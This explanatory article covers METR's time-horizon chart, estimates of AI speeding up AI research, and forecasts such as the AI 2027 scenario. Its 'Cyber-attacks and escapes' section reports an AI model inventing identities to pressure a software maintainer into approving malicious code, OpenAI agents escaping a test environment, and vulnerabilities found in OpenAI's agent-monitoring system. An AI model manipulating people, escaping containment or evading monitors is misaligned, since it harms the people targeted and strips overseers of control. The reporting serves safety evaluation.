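Models become more capable through more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and computing's contribution stays at 0.5, doubling the total pace of progress from 1 to 2 requires the contribution of algorithms to triple from 0.5 to 1.5. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, their contribution would have to rise 2.5-fold. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

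Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that treats the two as equally important, progress is proportional to √(labor × computing). With computing fixed, tripling progress requires nine times the labor, and doubling it requires four times. As researchers use up the easy improvements, they need still more labor to keep the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests about ten times, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

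The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If labor counted for two thirds and computing for one third, the first estimate would fall from 4–9 times to about 3–5. Staff reports are weak evidence, because developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Other estimates are lower: Kwa (2026) concluded from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per day that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, and others at METR disputed even that conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026.

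METR argued in 2025 that a tenfold speed-up would require agents to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. If Cotra is right, that part of the argument needs revision. METR found in October 2026 that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". But people and agents working together may be able to speed up research greatly at horizons too short for full automation.

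### Cyber-attacks and escapes

The inability argument applies less well to cyber-attacks, because a person can supply the plan, and METR explicitly excluded misuse from its 2025 argument. A test may also reveal behavior that a time horizon doesn't describe. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The attempt involved several coordinated steps and targeted a person as well as a computer system. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

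In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which shows that agents can combine many steps in real systems to reach a goal that nobody gave them. The escape doesn't show that they could keep money and computers and stay hidden for months, as rogue replication would require. It also doesn't give a time horizon, because nobody timed skilled people on the same break-in and the agents built on one another's work.

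Once a developer can no longer argue that its agents are incapable of harm, it has to show that it would detect harmful behavior. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI used up to July 21, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

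### Forecasts built on the trend

The METR chart also influences decisions that are not about a particular model. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and other experts use it to forecast capabilities and economic effects. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

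The project's AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, included a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one is shorter than the previous one by a fraction *ε*, all future doublings together take *D*/*ε* months. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon would become infinite after 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. The next table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and varies only how the doubling time changes.

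| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 29 months | Never |
| Equally long | 22 months | Never |
| 10% shorter | 17 months | 36 months |
| 20% shorter | 13 months | 18 months |

The choice of curve has fairly little effect on forecasts for horizons up to a working year, but a very large effect on forecasts for longer ones. Forecasters who expect an infinite horizon think that an agent that can plan, notice mistakes and correct them for a month might have all the skills it needs to do so for a year.

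Early results fell short of the curve. In August 2025, a LessWrong commenter in tdo's discussion pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would be eight times better within months. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 30 minutes in November, three doublings short of four hours. METR's results from November 2026 suggest that models have since passed the four-hour level, up to a year late.

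AI research may be speeding up sooner than in the AI 2027 scenario. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate of the research speedup at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario and reports that the estimate led many people to expect powerful AI earlier. Either AI can speed up research at shorter horizons than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. In both cases, forecasters can't read the pace of research directly from the horizon chart.

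Besides the growth rate, a forecast of this kind requires assumptions about how long a horizon an AI researcher needs, how much worse agents do on real projects than on tests, and how strongly faster research feeds back into the trend. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Forethought, a research organization, examines two obstacles to such rapid progress. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks more efficient algorithms might shorten experiments and training enough for the acceleration to continue.

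METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). That finding matters to the most aggressive forecasts, but outsiders can't examine METR's analysis of the bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.
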